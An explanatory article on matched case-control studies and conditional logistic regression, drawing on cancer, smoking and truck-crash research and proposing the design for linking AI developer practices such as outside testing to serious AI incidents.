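# Matched case-control studies of AI developer practices and serious incidents

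## What is a matched case-control study, and why consider one for AI incidents?

Investigators use a case-control study to look for the causes of an event. They collect units in which the event happened, called cases, and a sample of units in which it did not, called controls. They then look back to find how many in each group had some factor of interest beforehand. If the factor was more common among the cases, it is associated with a higher chance of the event. In a matched study, the investigators pick controls that resemble each case in specified ways, such as age and sex for patients, or time and place for vehicles. A case and its controls form a matched set.

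The design comes from medicine. According to *Epidemiological science and cancer control*, investigators in Germany, Britain and the United States compared lung cancer patients with controls between the 1930s and the 1950s and reported that the patients smoked more often. Traffic researchers later used the design to study truck defects and road features. Researchers could in principle also use it to study which AI developer practices, such as having outsiders test a model before release, are associated with fewer serious incidents. A serious incident is a dated event in which an AI system contributed to harm above a stated severity threshold.

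The units in such a study can be people, trucks, stretches of road or deployments of an AI system. Controls must come from the source population, which is all the units that would have entered the study as cases had the event happened to them. A chatbot that was never released could not have harmed a customer, so it cannot be a control for one that did. Nascimento, Leiva‐Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Study Design in Clinical and Epidemiologic Research*, add that investigators must sample controls without regard to whether they have the factor being studied, and must record the factor as it stood before the event. Companies change their practices after an incident, so a developer that set up a response team the following week should be recorded as not having had one.

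A count of cases alone cannot show whether a practice is associated with incidents. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) reviewed 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. In 77.1% of them, they found no evidence of the monitoring after release that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. But if such evidence is also missing for 77% of similar systems without incidents, then monitoring has no association with incidents. If it is missing for 90% of them, the systems that failed had more monitoring than the rest.

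### A worked example

*Analysis of matched case-control studies* (Pearce, 2016) describes a hypothetical population in which 390 people have a disease and 200,000 do not. Exactly half of the 200,000 have a factor that might cause the disease. An investigator takes all 390 cases and draws 390 controls at random from the healthy people, without matching.

| | Has the factor | Lacks the factor |
|---|---|---|
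| Cases | 180 | 210 |
| Controls | 195 | 195 |

The odds of the factor among the cases are 180 to 210, or 0.857. Among the controls they are 195 to 195, or 1. The odds ratio is the first figure divided by the second:

(180 / 210) ÷ (195 / 195) = 0.86

An odds ratio of 1 means no association. A ratio above 1 means the factor is more common among cases than controls, and a ratio below 1 means it is less common. In this table the factor looks mildly protective, but the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) runs from 0.65 to 1.14, which includes 1.

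An investigator who had examined the whole population would have found 100,000 healthy people with the factor and 100,000 without it. The odds ratio would still have been 0.86, with an interval of 0.70 to 1.05. The sample gives the same odds ratio because the investigator drew the same fraction of healthy people, 0.195%, from both columns, and that fraction cancels when one column is divided by the other. The study needs records on 780 people instead of 200,390, but its interval is somewhat wider.

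A case-control study cannot give the risk itself, because the investigator chooses the number of controls and so determines the share of cases in the table. When the event is rare, the odds ratio is very close to the ratio of risks. In Pearce's population, 0.180% of the people with the factor fall ill and 0.210% of those without it, so the ratio of risks is 0.86, the same as the odds ratio. When the outcome is common, the two can differ widely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed software developers who use AI coding agents. Of the respondents who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% (103 of 147) often approved some type of agent action without close review, compared with 43% (20 of 46) of those who knew of none. The first share is about 1.6 times the second, but the odds ratio is 3.02, so reading it as "three times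 as likely" would greatly overstate the difference.

Pearce built a trap into his example. Splitting the table by age gives these figures:

- Young people: 80 cases with the factor and 10 without; 156 controls with it and 39 without. The odds ratio is (80 × 39) / (10 × 156) = 2.00.
- Old people: 100 cases with the factor and 200 without; 39 controls with it and 156 without. The odds ratio is (100 × 156) / (200 × 39) = 2.00.

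The factor is associated with doubled odds of disease in both age groups, but it looks slightly protective when the groups are combined. This happens because most of the cases are old, and old people seldom have the factor. Age is a confounder because it influences both the factor and the disease, which distorts the association between them.

The same thing could easily happen with AI, with outside testing as the factor and exposure, meaning the amount and kind of use during which an incident could happen, in place of age. Suppose that developers of heavily used systems test more, and that these systems have more occasions to do harm. If Pearce's numbers were rearranged to fit this example, testing would be associated with half the odds of an incident among both heavily and lightly used systems, but the pooled table would show an odds ratio of 1.17, making testing look slightly harmful.

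Matching is meant to help with confounders, but the analysis still has to correct for them. If Pearce's investigator matches on age, the 90 young cases get 90 young controls and the 300 old cases get 300 old ones. The pooled odds ratio is now 1.68, which is still wrong. It returns to 2.00 only when the analysis compares cases with controls of their own age. Matching makes that estimate slightly more precise (the interval is 1.42 to 2.81, against 1.38 to 2.89 without matching) because no age group ends up with many controls and hardly any cases.

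Matching can even bias the results if the analysis ignores it. Pearce imagines a study of poverty and death that uses a living sibling as the control for each person who died. Poverty runs in families, so cases and their controls tend to be similarly poor or rich, and the association nearly disappears. Investigators sometimes accept this problem to control for things they can't easily measure. *Thrombosis after Travel* describes a study by Cannegieter and colleagues that used patients' partners as controls because partners share many habits that are hard to measure. Partners also tend to travel together, and travel was the factor under study, so the investigators had to remove the resulting bias in the analysis. A study of AI developers that took its controls from the same company as its cases would face a harder version of this problem, since two products of one company will often be developed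 under the same practices, and such a pair gives no information about practices that differ between companies.

### Why the design suits rare events

The obvious alternative is a cohort study, in which investigators enrol units with and without the factor, follow them all, and wait for events. This takes many units or a long time. After the first case-control studies of smoking, the British researchers Doll and Hill enrolled 40,701 doctors, whom they and their successors followed for 50 years. An analysis of smoking and stroke in the Nurses' Health Study needed 118,539 women and eight years. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (Jiang and Colditz, 2026) uses that analysis as the model for cohorts of AI agents and notes that rarer outcomes call for more agents, longer follow-up or both.

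Suppose that one AI deployment in 10,000 has a serious incident in a given year. To observe about 100 incidents in a year, a cohort study would have to follow a million deployments and record the practices behind each one. A case-control study would start with the same 100 incidents, add perhaps four controls for each, and need records on only 500 deployments. This assumes that somebody has already noticed and recorded the incidents, which is a large assumption for AI.

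Sampling controls saves much work only when information is hard to collect. According to *Current Approaches to Vaccine Safety Using Observational Data*, the design is most useful for rare events when investigators still have to collect the data, and has little advantage over other designs when a health system's records already contain everything they need. AI looks more like the first situation. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that existing initiatives for reporting AI incidents do not systematically record what an investigator needs to identify causes, so someone would have to research the practices behind each case and each control. If the study covered only the dozen or so companies that build the most capable models, however, investigators might as well research all of them, and sampling controls would save very little work.

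Smoking is the best-known test of how far case-control results can be trusted, and the outcome is fairly encouraging. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* gives a summary odds ratio of 5.43 for the 25 case-control studies of lung cancer in the American report of 1964, with single studies ranging from 0.8 to 35.4. All but two of the 25 found a statistically significant positive association. The seven cohort studies in the same report gave a summary mortality ratio of 10.8. If the cohort studies are the better guide, the case-control studies got the direction of the effect right but underestimated its size by about half. Errors this large would not hide an effect as big as that of smoking, but they probably would hide the effect of a developer practice that cut the odds of an incident by a fifth.

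Much of the error in such studies comes from how the controls are chosen. *How to Ask the Right Question and Find the Right Answer*, a guide for transplant researchers, calls control selection the design's "Achilles heel" because it can be hard to determine in advance who belongs to the source population. The guide also warns of recall bias, since people who have suffered the event may remember the past more thoroughly than people who have not. Similarly, a company under investigation after an incident might produce far more paperwork about its testing than a company that is not under investigation.

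### Developer practices, and what one would want to know about them

A practice is something a developer does or does not do, such as outside testing before release, a staged rollout (in which a small group of users gets the system first), monitoring after release, or keeping a standing team that responds to incidents. Developers have written some practices into their safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists evaluations for dangerous capabilities, security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), safeguards at deployment, and conditions for halting development. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on indicators of safety.

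All of these practices cost money and some delay releases, so it would be useful to know which are associated with fewer serious incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes prevention, including through better organisational practices, as the main goal of studying incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists evaluating safety measures as one use of incident reports.

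"Go with" can mean several things, however. An association means only that incidents are more or less frequent where a practice is present. A prediction uses associations to estimate how likely an incident is next year, given what a developer does. That is enough for an insurer setting a premium or a regulator deciding where to send a handful of inspectors. Neither needs to know why the practice and the incidents are related, as long as the relation continues to hold.

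The causal effect of a practice is the difference between how many incidents a developer would have if it adopted the practice and how many it would have if it did not. A regulator needs to know this before making outside testing compulsory, and a developer needs to know it before paying for the testing. Suppose that cautious companies hire outside testers and also train their engineers well, and that only the training prevents harm. Outside testing would then predict a low rate of incidents quite reliably, but a law requiring all other companies to use it would not prevent any incidents.

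A case-control study measures an association. How strongly that association supports a causal effect depends on how well the matching and analysis have dealt with confounders, which is a matter of judgement. In the survey of coding agent users, for example, heavy users may come across more incidents simply because they spend more time with agents, and they may also be quicker to let an agent's actions through unchecked. The survey adjusted for how often and how long respondents had used agents, and for how they were recruited, and the odds ratio fell only from 3.02 to 2.76. It would still be rash to conclude that hearing about incidents makes people careless.

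### What exists for AI so far

Repeated searches up to December 2026 found no published matched case-control study that links developer practices to AI incidents. Most of the empirical work describes cases. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, sorted 499 incidents by the kind of failure, the harm and the people harmed, and cautioned that reporting bias may disguise how common each harm is. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving children but reports only counts of them. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) combines interviews and a survey of developers with 874 coded incidents, but it uses the incidents to check whether developers worry about the right failures. It does not connect a given developer's practices to that developer's incidents.

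Some researchers have borrowed from epidemiology for a different purpose, to study trends in AI incidents over time. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, estimate whether a type of harm is growing faster than the use that leads to it. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) treats incident counts as a noisy signal of which phase a problem has reached.

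Mumtaz and her co-authors came closest to the missing study by comparing two groups within their 480 incidents. The organisation's own monitoring had detected 24 of them, and outsiders such as journalists, users and regulators had revealed the other 456. The researchers rated 87.5% of the first group as at least partly compliant with the AI Act's monitoring rule, and 5.3% of the second. Part of this large gap comes from the rating method, which used how an incident came to light as one criterion for compliance. The comparison also cannot show whether monitoring makes incidents less likely, because all 480 systems had an incident. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that the group of 24 is small and may consist of better-run organisations, and write that "ideally, a matched design would strengthen the causal claim".

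The matched case-control study is still a proposal for AI, so the evidence on how well it works has to come from fields that have used it. Road safety is the closest of these, because the units studied there are also often machines that companies build, maintain and operate under public rules.

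## How does conditional logit turn matched sets into an estimate?

Conditional logit is a regression that compares each case only with its own controls. Schauberger, Klug and Berger (2024), in *Random forests for the analysis of matched case–control studies*, call it the standard method for such studies, although they propose a more flexible alternative. It builds on ordinary logistic regression, which models the odds of an event. If P is the probability that a unit has a serious incident, and x is 1 for units with the practice under study and 0 for units without it, the model is

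log(P / (1 − P)) = α + βx

The intercept α is the log of the odds for a unit without the practice. The slope β is the difference in log odds between units with the practice and units without it, so exp(β) is the odds ratio. Each additional variable adds its own term.

### Why investigators can sample on the outcome

The model describes how the event depends on the practice, but a case-control study selects units by whether the event happened. IARC's *Unconditional Logistic Regression for Large Strata* explains why this does no harm to the slope. It is a chapter of a 1980 textbook that the statisticians Breslow and Day wrote for the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC). Suppose an investigator samples a fraction π₁ of the units that had the event and a fraction π₀ of those that did not. Whatever the value of x, the odds of the event among the sampled units are the odds in the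 population multiplied by π₁/π₀. In logs:

log odds in the sample = α + log(π₁/π₀) + βx

Sampling shifts the intercept by log(π₁/π₀) and does not change the slope β. In Pearce's hypothetical population, the investigator samples all 390 cases (π₁ = 1) and 0.195% of the healthy people (π₀ = 0.00195). The intercept is −6.17 in the population and 0.07 in the sample, a difference of 6.24, which equals log(1/0.00195). The slope is −0.15 in both, which gives the odds ratio of 0.86.

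This argument assumes that each unit is included or excluded separately, but most studies fix the numbers of cases and controls in advance. According to the same chapter, Prentice and Pyke proved in 1979 that the ordinary analysis still gives the right slope and standard error.

The sampling fractions may depend on the outcome, but they must not also depend on the practice. For example, a study of AI deployments might include every case, but developers who commission outside tests might be twice as willing to open their records when asked to provide a control. Testing would then be overrepresented among the controls, and the estimated odds ratio would be half its true value, so a useless test would appear to halve the odds of an incident. This follows from a formula for selection bias that Breslow derives in *Case-Control Studies*, although his verbal example has the error going the other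 way, apparently by mistake.

### When the odds ratio is a ratio of risks or rates

The odds ratio from a case-control study can estimate different quantities, depending on when the investigator samples the controls. Pearce (2011) gives an example with 10,000 people who have a factor and 10,000 who lack it. During follow-up, 1,813 in the first group and 952 in the second fall ill.

| Where the controls come from | What the odds ratio estimates | Value |
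|---|---|---|
| Everyone present at the start | Ratio of risks (share who fall ill) | 1.90 |
| People still at risk at the time of each case | Ratio of rates (cases per person-year) | 2.00 |
| People still healthy at the end | Ratio of odds | 2.10 |

The three values would be practically the same if the disease were rare.

Sampling controls at the time of each case suits a population of AI deployments because deployments constantly launch and shut down. A deployment that serves as a control in March can become a case in June, and it can be a control more than once. With this sampling, the odds ratio estimates the rate ratio whether or not the event is rare. However, either the share of units with the practice must stay stable over the study, or the analysis must compare cases and controls from the same time. Knol, Vandenbroucke and Scott (2008) reviewed published case-control studies and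 found that their odds ratios depended on a stable share far more often than on rarity, though none of the investigators had mentioned this assumption. If outside testing spread quickly among AI developers during a study, the investigators would have to match on date.

### From a matched set to a likelihood

Units in different matched sets can have very different odds of an incident. A set of medical chatbots with millions of users might have a higher baseline than a set of little-used translation tools. Conditional logit gives each set i its own intercept, αᵢ, to account for these differences, then removes the intercepts from the calculation.

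Take a set of two deployments, A and B. The probability that A has an incident and B does not is P_A(1 − P_B), assuming that an incident in one does not affect the other. The probability of the reverse is P_B(1 − P_A). The design guarantees that exactly one of the two had an incident. Given that, the probability that it was A is

P_A(1 − P_B) / [P_A(1 − P_B) + P_B(1 − P_A)]

Dividing the top and the bottom by (1 − P_A)(1 − P_B) turns the probabilities into odds, and the model gives the odds as exp(αᵢ + βx):

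exp(αᵢ + βx_A) / [exp(αᵢ + βx_A) + exp(αᵢ + βx_B)]

Every term contains the factor exp(αᵢ), so it cancels:

exp(βx_A) / [exp(βx_A) + exp(βx_B)]

The same steps work for a case with several controls. The contribution of a set is

exp(βx of the case) / sum of exp(βx) over all units in the set

The conditional likelihood is the product of the contributions from all the sets, and the estimate of β is the value that maximizes it. The likelihood is called "conditional" because we take the number of cases in each set as given.

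Estimating the intercepts along with β in an ordinary logistic regression gives a biased odds ratio when the matched sets are small. With 200 pairs, the regression has to estimate 200 intercepts from 400 units. IARC's *Conditional Logistic Regression for Matched Sets*, another chapter by Breslow and Day, shows that the estimate for pairs is the square of the correct odds ratio, so a true 2 comes out as 4 and a true 0.5 as 0.25. The error shrinks as the sets grow. With two cases and two controls per set, a true odds ratio of 2 comes out at about 2.5, and with ten of each the estimate is only about 4% too high.

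### An example with 200 pairs

Suppose that investigators match 200 AI deployments that had a serious incident with 200 that did not, one to one, and record whether outsiders tested each system before release. These numbers are invented:

| Pairs | Number |
|---|---|
| Only the case had outside testing | 35 |
| Only the control had outside testing | 65 |
| Both had it, or neither did | 100 |

In the 100 pairs of the last row, x is the same for both deployments. Each of these pairs contributes 1/2 to the likelihood whatever the value of β, so the estimate depends only on the 100 discordant pairs, in which only one deployment had testing.

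Write ψ for the odds ratio, exp(β). A pair in which only the case had testing contributes ψ/(1 + ψ), and a pair in which only the control had it contributes 1/(1 + ψ). Apart from a constant, the likelihood is

[ψ / (1 + ψ)]³⁵ × [1 / (1 + ψ)]⁶⁵

This is largest when ψ/(1 + ψ) equals 0.35, the share of discordant pairs in which the case had testing. Solving for ψ gives

ψ = 35 / 65 = 0.54

For simple pairs, then, conditional logit divides one count by another. The standard error of the log odds ratio is √(1/35 + 1/65) = 0.21. The log of 0.54 is −0.62, and adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives −1.03 and −0.21. Converting these limits back from logs gives a 95% interval of about 0.36 to 0.81.

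If testing had no association with incidents, each discordant pair would be like the toss of a fair coin. A split at least as uneven as 35 to 65 would occur about four times in a thousand, so chance is an unlikely explanation. McNemar's test is the formal version of this comparison, and IARC's *Classical Methods of Analysis of Matched Data* recommends it for pairs.

Among deployments alike on the matching characteristics, the estimated odds of a serious incident are 46% lower for those with outside testing. This is only an association, because the calculation does not adjust for hidden differences between the two deployments in a pair.

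### What drops out of the calculation

Suppose another characteristic, z, has the same value for every unit in a set and adds γz to the log odds. The factor exp(γz) then appears in every term of that set's contribution and cancels, just as exp(αᵢ) does. For pairs, *Conditional Logistic Regression for Matched Pairs Data* notes that the method is equivalent to a logistic regression without an intercept on the differences between each case and its control. A characteristic that both units share has a difference of zero, so it drops out.

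Nobody needs to have recorded z. If an investigator matches two chatbots on country, sector and month, they also share the same laws and much the same press attention, so these factors can't distort the comparison. Investigators sometimes use siblings or partners as controls for the same reason, to remove hidden factors that the pair shares.

A factor cancels this way only if it is the same across the whole set and multiplies the odds of all its units equally. If the case's developer is more careless than the control's, the intercept does not absorb the difference. It also does not absorb a hidden factor that makes testing more effective in some sets than in others, because the model has a single β for all sets. Traffic researchers use random-parameter models to relax this assumption.

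The same cancellation makes it impossible to estimate the effect of anything the whole set shares. In 1959, Mantel and Haenszel called trying to measure the effect of a matching factor a "logical absurdity" and complained that they often had to restrain investigators from attempting it. If one developer supplies a case and all its controls, that set cannot be used to estimate the effect of the developer's company-wide practices either.

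An investigator can still ask whether the effect of a practice varies with a characteristic shared within each matched set. Breslow and Day do this with Mack and colleagues' study of endometrial cancer in a retirement community near Los Angeles, which matched women on age. The odds ratio for a history of gall-bladder disease is 7.0 among women under 70 (seven discordant pairs against one) and 1.5 among older women (six against four). With so few pairs, chance could easily explain the difference. Similarly, a study that matched AI deployments on sector could estimate whether outside testing is associated with a larger reduction in incidents in hospitals than in banks, but not whether hospitals have more incidents than banks.

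### What more controls per case add

When cases are scarce and controls are plentiful, investigators can use several controls for each case. If m of the M + 1 units in a set have the practice, the probability that the case is one of them is

mψ / (mψ + M + 1 − m)

Suppose a case has four controls, and two of the five deployments had outside testing. If testing has no association with incidents, the probability that the case is one of those two is 2/5, or 40%. If the odds ratio is 0.54, the probability is about 26%. The estimate of ψ is the value at which the sum of these probabilities over all the sets equals the number of cases that had the practice.

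The gain from extra controls diminishes quickly. When the odds ratio is near 1, M controls per case give about M/(M + 1) of the precision that an unlimited number would give, where precision is the inverse of the variance:

| Controls per case | Share of possible precision |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 10 | 91% |

By this rule, using four controls for each of the 200 cases in the example would narrow the interval from 0.36–0.81 to roughly 0.39–0.75, if the estimate stayed the same. Unlimited controls would narrow it only to about 0.40–0.72, the same as using 400 pairs instead of 200. Extra controls also reduce the number of cases needed. By a related formula of Breslow's, 125 cases with four controls each give about the same power as 200 cases with one each.

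The Los Angeles study shows the gain from extra controls in real data. It has 63 cases with four controls each. When Breslow and Day use only the first control for each case, only the case took oestrogens in 29 pairs and only the control did in 3, so the odds ratio is 9.67, with an exact interval of 3.0 to 49.6. With all four controls, the odds ratio is 7.95, with an approximate interval of 3.3 to 19.9. The rule of thumb is a poor guide when an association is this strong, and more controls can then be worth collecting.

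### Why the analysis must account for the matching

Pearce's example of siblings and poverty showed that matching can bias the results if the analysis ignores it. Breslow gives a numerical example in which a factor multiplies the disease rate by five in both men and women. Sex has no effect on the disease, but 90% of men and only 10% of women have the factor. If the investigator samples controls without matching, a single table gives the correct odds ratio of 5. If the investigator matches controls to cases on sex, a single table gives an odds ratio of 2. Most of the cases are men, so matching fills the control group with men, most of whom have the factor. The analysis gives 5 again only when it compares men with men and women with women.

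Matching here introduced a bias, which Pearce described as confounding. Mansournia, Jewell and Greenland (2018), in *Case–control matching*, object to that term because confounding depends on causes in the source population, which matching cannot change. They call it an intentional selection bias, which the investigator creates by choosing controls. Under either name, the analysis has to remove it. The bias disappears if the practice has no effect, but otherwise it usually pulls the odds ratio towards 1, so an analysis that ignores the matching tends to understate effects.

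Ignoring the matching understates associations more in some datasets than in others. In a study of oesophageal cancer on the Iranian shore of the Caspian Sea, investigators matched cases with controls of similar age from the same village. Both diet and cancer varied a great deal between villages. The coefficients that IARC reports give an odds ratio for owning a garden of 0.44 in the fully matched analysis and 0.74 in the analysis that ignores the matching. In a Singapore study of the same cancer, matched on age and hospital, the two analyses gave nearly the same results.

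Pearce argues that only some matched designs need conditional logit, although many textbooks conclude that all of them do. If the investigators matched only on broad categories, such as sex and five-year age group, many pairs have identical matching values. The investigators can then merge those pairs into larger groups and run an ordinary logistic regression with a term for each group. In Pearce's age-matched example, keeping the pairs separate leaves the odds ratio unchanged but widens the confidence interval slightly, to 1.40–2.89. Conditional logit is necessary when the sets are individual, as with siblings, or when the investigators match on so many characteristics that hardly any two sets are alike.

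Mansournia and colleagues add that a matched analysis can leave some confounding if the matching is loose. Cancer risk can rise considerably within a five-year age band, and the same would apply to AI deployments matched on a band of one to ten million users. They suggest adding a variable for where each unit lies within its band.

### Overmatching

Matching on more characteristics may seem safer, but it can make a study worse. Epidemiologists call this overmatching.

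Suppose nearly all developers in one city commission outside tests, developers in another rarely do, and the city does not affect the risk of harm. If investigators match on city, both deployments in a pair will usually have had testing, or neither will. In the 200-pair example, the number of discordant pairs might fall from 100 to 20. If those split 7 to 13, the odds ratio is still 0.54, but the interval widens to 0.21–1.35. Because it now includes 1, investigators can no longer rule out that testing makes no difference. Breslow calculated the loss of precision for studies that match on broad groups instead of pairs. When a characteristic has no effect on the disease but is strongly associated with the factor under study (an odds ratio of 10), matching on it raises the variance by 26% to 44%, depending on the size of the factor's effect.

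Matching on a consequence of the practice is a more serious error because it biases the estimate. Blood pressure drugs are meant to prevent heart attacks by lowering blood pressure. A study that matched patients on their blood pressure during treatment would compare people in whom the drug had worked with people who never needed it, and Breslow calls such data "completely useless" for estimating the effect of treatment. The same problem would arise in a study of outside testing that matched deployments on the number of known flaws left at release. Testing presumably prevents incidents by finding flaws that the developer then fixes, so this matching would remove much of the effect being studied. A later analysis can correct the bias only if the investigators know the sampling fractions well enough to undo the matching, which they rarely do.

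Mansournia and colleagues recommend matching only on a few strong confounders that investigators can measure well, and adjusting for weaker ones in the regression. In medicine this often means matching on age, sex and perhaps one more characteristic. Following this advice loses little precision. Breslow calculated that even under quite extreme confounding, not matching loses no more than 26% of the precision, provided that the analysis still adjusts for the confounder. Finding close matches also takes effort that could go into collecting more controls, and the study loses any case that has no match.

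### When few sets are informative

The formulas for estimates and intervals work well when there are many discordant pairs. When there are few, the estimated odds ratio tends to be too far from 1, which makes effects look stronger than they are. This is called sparse-data bias. Suppose the true odds ratio is 0.5 and a study has 12 discordant pairs. The expected split is 4 pairs in which only the case had testing to 8 in which only the control did, which gives the right estimate. If chance shifts the split to 2 and 10, the estimate is 0.2, too low by a factor of 2.5. If chance shifts it equally far the other way, to 6 and 6, the estimate is 1, too high by a factor of only 2, so the errors don't balance out. With very few pairs, the estimate can also be absurd. If the true odds ratio is 0.54 and there are five discordant pairs, about 12% of studies will have no pairs in which only the case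 had testing, and their estimated odds ratio will be zero.

Even a study with many pairs can have this problem once investigators adjust for other factors. In the Los Angeles data, the odds ratio for gall-bladder disease is 2.6, from 18 discordant pairs (13 against 5). To control for high blood pressure, an investigator could keep only the pairs in which both women had it or neither did. That leaves eight discordant pairs (7 against 1), and the odds ratio rises to 7.0. Conditional logit with blood pressure as a second variable also uses the excluded pairs and gives 2.65, but it assumes that blood pressure multiplies the odds by the same amount in every set. Adding many such variables brings the bias back, because each one uses up some of the information in the discordant sets.

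Missing records further reduce the number of informative pairs. Teoh, Carter and colleagues (2016) collected 197 pairs of trucks for *Crash Risk Factors for Interstate Large Trucks in North Carolina*, but could use only 137 to study brake defects because a missing brake measurement on one truck removed both from the analysis.

Mansournia and colleagues suggest penalised methods for sparse data, which pull extreme estimates towards more plausible values. These methods reduce the bias but cannot supply information that the data lack. With five discordant pairs, the result would depend heavily on how strong a penalty the investigators chose.

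## What has the design shown about trucks, roads and self-driving cars?

Road-safety researchers have taken their controls from traffic passing the site of a crash, from stretches of road without crashes, and from other crashes. The odds ratio can generally indicate whether a factor is associated with a higher risk of crashing only when the controls are vehicles or roads without crashes. It is easy to misread results from studies that compare crashes with other crashes as showing the same thing.

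### Trucks that passed the same spot

In the 1980s, Howard Stein and Ian Jones studied large trucks that had crashed in Washington State. For each one, they randomly picked three control trucks from the traffic at the same place and time of day one week later. Police officers who specialised in commercial vehicles inspected both the crashed trucks and the control trucks.

Stein and Jones (1988) reported in *Crash involvement of large trucks by configuration* that trucks pulling two trailers were overrepresented in crashes by a factor of two to three, regardless of driver age, hours of driving, cargo weight or fleet type. But on Indiana interstates between 1989 and 1991, trucks with two trailers had no higher crash risk overall, and crashed more than expected only on snow, ice or slush.

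The same inspections produced the first estimates for defects. *Defective equipment and tractor-trailer crash involvement* (Jones and Stein, 1989) reported that 77% of the crashed tractor-trailers had a defect that warranted a citation, compared with 66% of the trucks that had not crashed. For defects serious enough to take the truck off the road, the shares were 41% and 31%. The unadjusted odds ratios are about 1.7 and 1.5. In the adjusted analysis, brake defects were associated with about one and a half times the risk of crashing, and steering defects with at least twice the risk. *Effect of driver hours of service on tractor-trailer crash involvement* (Jones and Stein, 1987) also found that drivers who had driven for more than eight hours had almost twice the risk of those who had driven less.

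Stopping trucks in traffic also accounts for exposure. A truck that uses a road every day is seven times as likely to be there on a given day as one that uses it once a week, so trucks enter the control group in proportion to how much they drive. Controls drawn from a register of licensed trucks would include many that are rarely driven.

### 197 pairs in North Carolina

Teoh and colleagues repeated the design in North Carolina with crashes from September 2010 to December 2012. Each case was a heavy truck in a crash that killed someone or injured someone whom an ambulance took from the scene. All the trucks belonged to haulage companies that operate across state lines. For each case, a state trooper went to the same road, within five miles of the crash, and stopped the third eligible truck that passed in the same direction of travel. Taking the third truck kept troopers from picking ones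 that looked neglected. The control also matched the case on truck type, four-hour period of the day, and weekday or weekend. Troopers gave both trucks the same full inspection, but they could inspect the control up to two months after the crash, when the weather or traffic might have changed.

The published totals and odds ratios are enough to work out the discordant pairs:

| Factor | Only the crashed truck had it | Only the control had it | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
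|---|---|---|---|
| Any defect | 65 | 21 | 3.10 (1.89–5.06) |
| Any out-of-service defect | 60 | 13 | 4.62 (2.53–8.41) |
| Out-of-service brake defect | 22 | 7 | 3.14 (1.34–7.36) |
| Out-of-service tyre defect | 27 | 3 | 9.00 (2.73–29.67) |
| Carrier with 100 or more crashes per 1,000 trucks | 55 | 32 | 1.72 (1.11–2.66) |
| Carrier with 10 or more fatal crashes per 1,000 trucks | 42 | 4 | 10.50 (3.77–29.28) |
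| Driver on a short-haul exemption | 29 | 6 | 4.83 (2.01–11.64) |
| Antilock brakes on the tractor | 9 | 26 | 0.35 (0.16–0.74) |

An out-of-service defect is one that must be repaired before the truck may continue. Brake defects this serious roughly tripled the odds of a crash. Brake violations of any severity had an odds ratio of only 1.45, with an interval that includes 1. That estimate is close to the figure of one and a half from Washington.

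The brake results also differ by type of crash, as one would expect if bad brakes cause crashes. Worn brakes make it harder for a truck to stop in time, but they shouldn't make other vehicles more likely to hit it. When the truck hit another vehicle, the odds ratio for any brake violation was 8.50, based on 17 pairs in which only the crashed truck had a violation and 2 in which only the control truck did. When another vehicle hit the truck, the odds ratio was 0.62, and the corresponding counts were 8 and 13. Both estimates are very imprecise, and the first has an interval of 1.96 to 36.79.

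The crash itself may have caused some of the defects. The inspection form had a code for crash damage, so in principle Teoh and colleagues could have excluded those defects. They tested the code on violations that a crash is unlikely to cause, such as missing placards and administrative faults. Inspectors had marked many of these as crash damage, at about the same rate as other violations, so the researchers concluded that the code was unreliable and left it out of the main analysis.

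Defects caused by the crash itself could greatly inflate the odds ratio. Inspectors found out-of-service defects on 77 crashed trucks and 30 controls. If the crash had caused the defects on a third of the 77 trucks, spread evenly over the pairs, the odds ratio would fall from 4.62 to about 2.1. If it had caused the defects on 61% of them, the odds ratio would be 1. The brake estimates are probably less affected than the tyre estimates, because the researchers used only pairs in which inspectors could measure the brakes on both trucks, which excluded some badly damaged trucks.

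### The company behind the truck

The carrier results are the closest precedent for a study of AI developers, because they link a company's record to whether one of its vehicles crashed. Teoh and colleagues took each carrier's crashes over the previous 24 months from a federal database and divided them by its number of trucks, since a carrier with 500 trucks will almost certainly have had some crashes. They counted all reportable crashes, regardless of fault. A high rate of crashes of any kind was associated with an odds ratio for a crash of 1.72, compared with 3.25 for a high rate of injury crashes and 10.50 for a high rate of fatal crashes.

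The last figure may be inflated, because the researchers looked up each record within a few weeks of the crash and do not mention removing the crash that had made the truck a case. A single fatal crash puts any carrier with 100 trucks or fewer over the threshold of 10 per 1,000, and 75 of the 197 crashes in the study were fatal. If those crashes were already in the database, part of the association comes from counting the same crash as both the outcome and part of the carrier's record. The measure that counts all crashes is less vulnerable to this problem, because a single crash puts only carriers with ten trucks or fewer over its threshold.

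A carrier's inspection record was much less informative than its crash record. Carriers that had failed at least 10% of their vehicle inspections operated 139 of the crashed trucks and 136 of the controls, an odds ratio of 1.08 (0.69–1.69). Yet a serious defect on the truck itself was strongly associated with crashing. The 10% threshold may have been too low to separate good carriers from bad ones, since about 70% of the trucks in both groups belonged to carriers above it. But AI studies could easily find a similar gap, because a developer's general testing record may be a poor guide to how it tested the system that failed.

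The odds ratio of 4.83 for the short-haul exemption surprised the researchers. The exemption frees drivers from keeping a logbook of their hours if they stay within 100 miles of their base, work less than 12 hours a day and don't spend nights on the road. These drivers use more minor roads, which have higher crash rates, but that can't explain the result, because the controls came from the same roads. Teoh and colleagues suggest that carriers may give local work to less safe drivers or older trucks, or that drivers who switch to local jobs sleep badly. Among the crashed trucks, 15% of those on the exemption belonged to carriers with a single truck, compared with 3% of the others. The sample was too small to separate these explanations, so the study does not show that requiring logbooks from short-haul drivers would prevent crashes.

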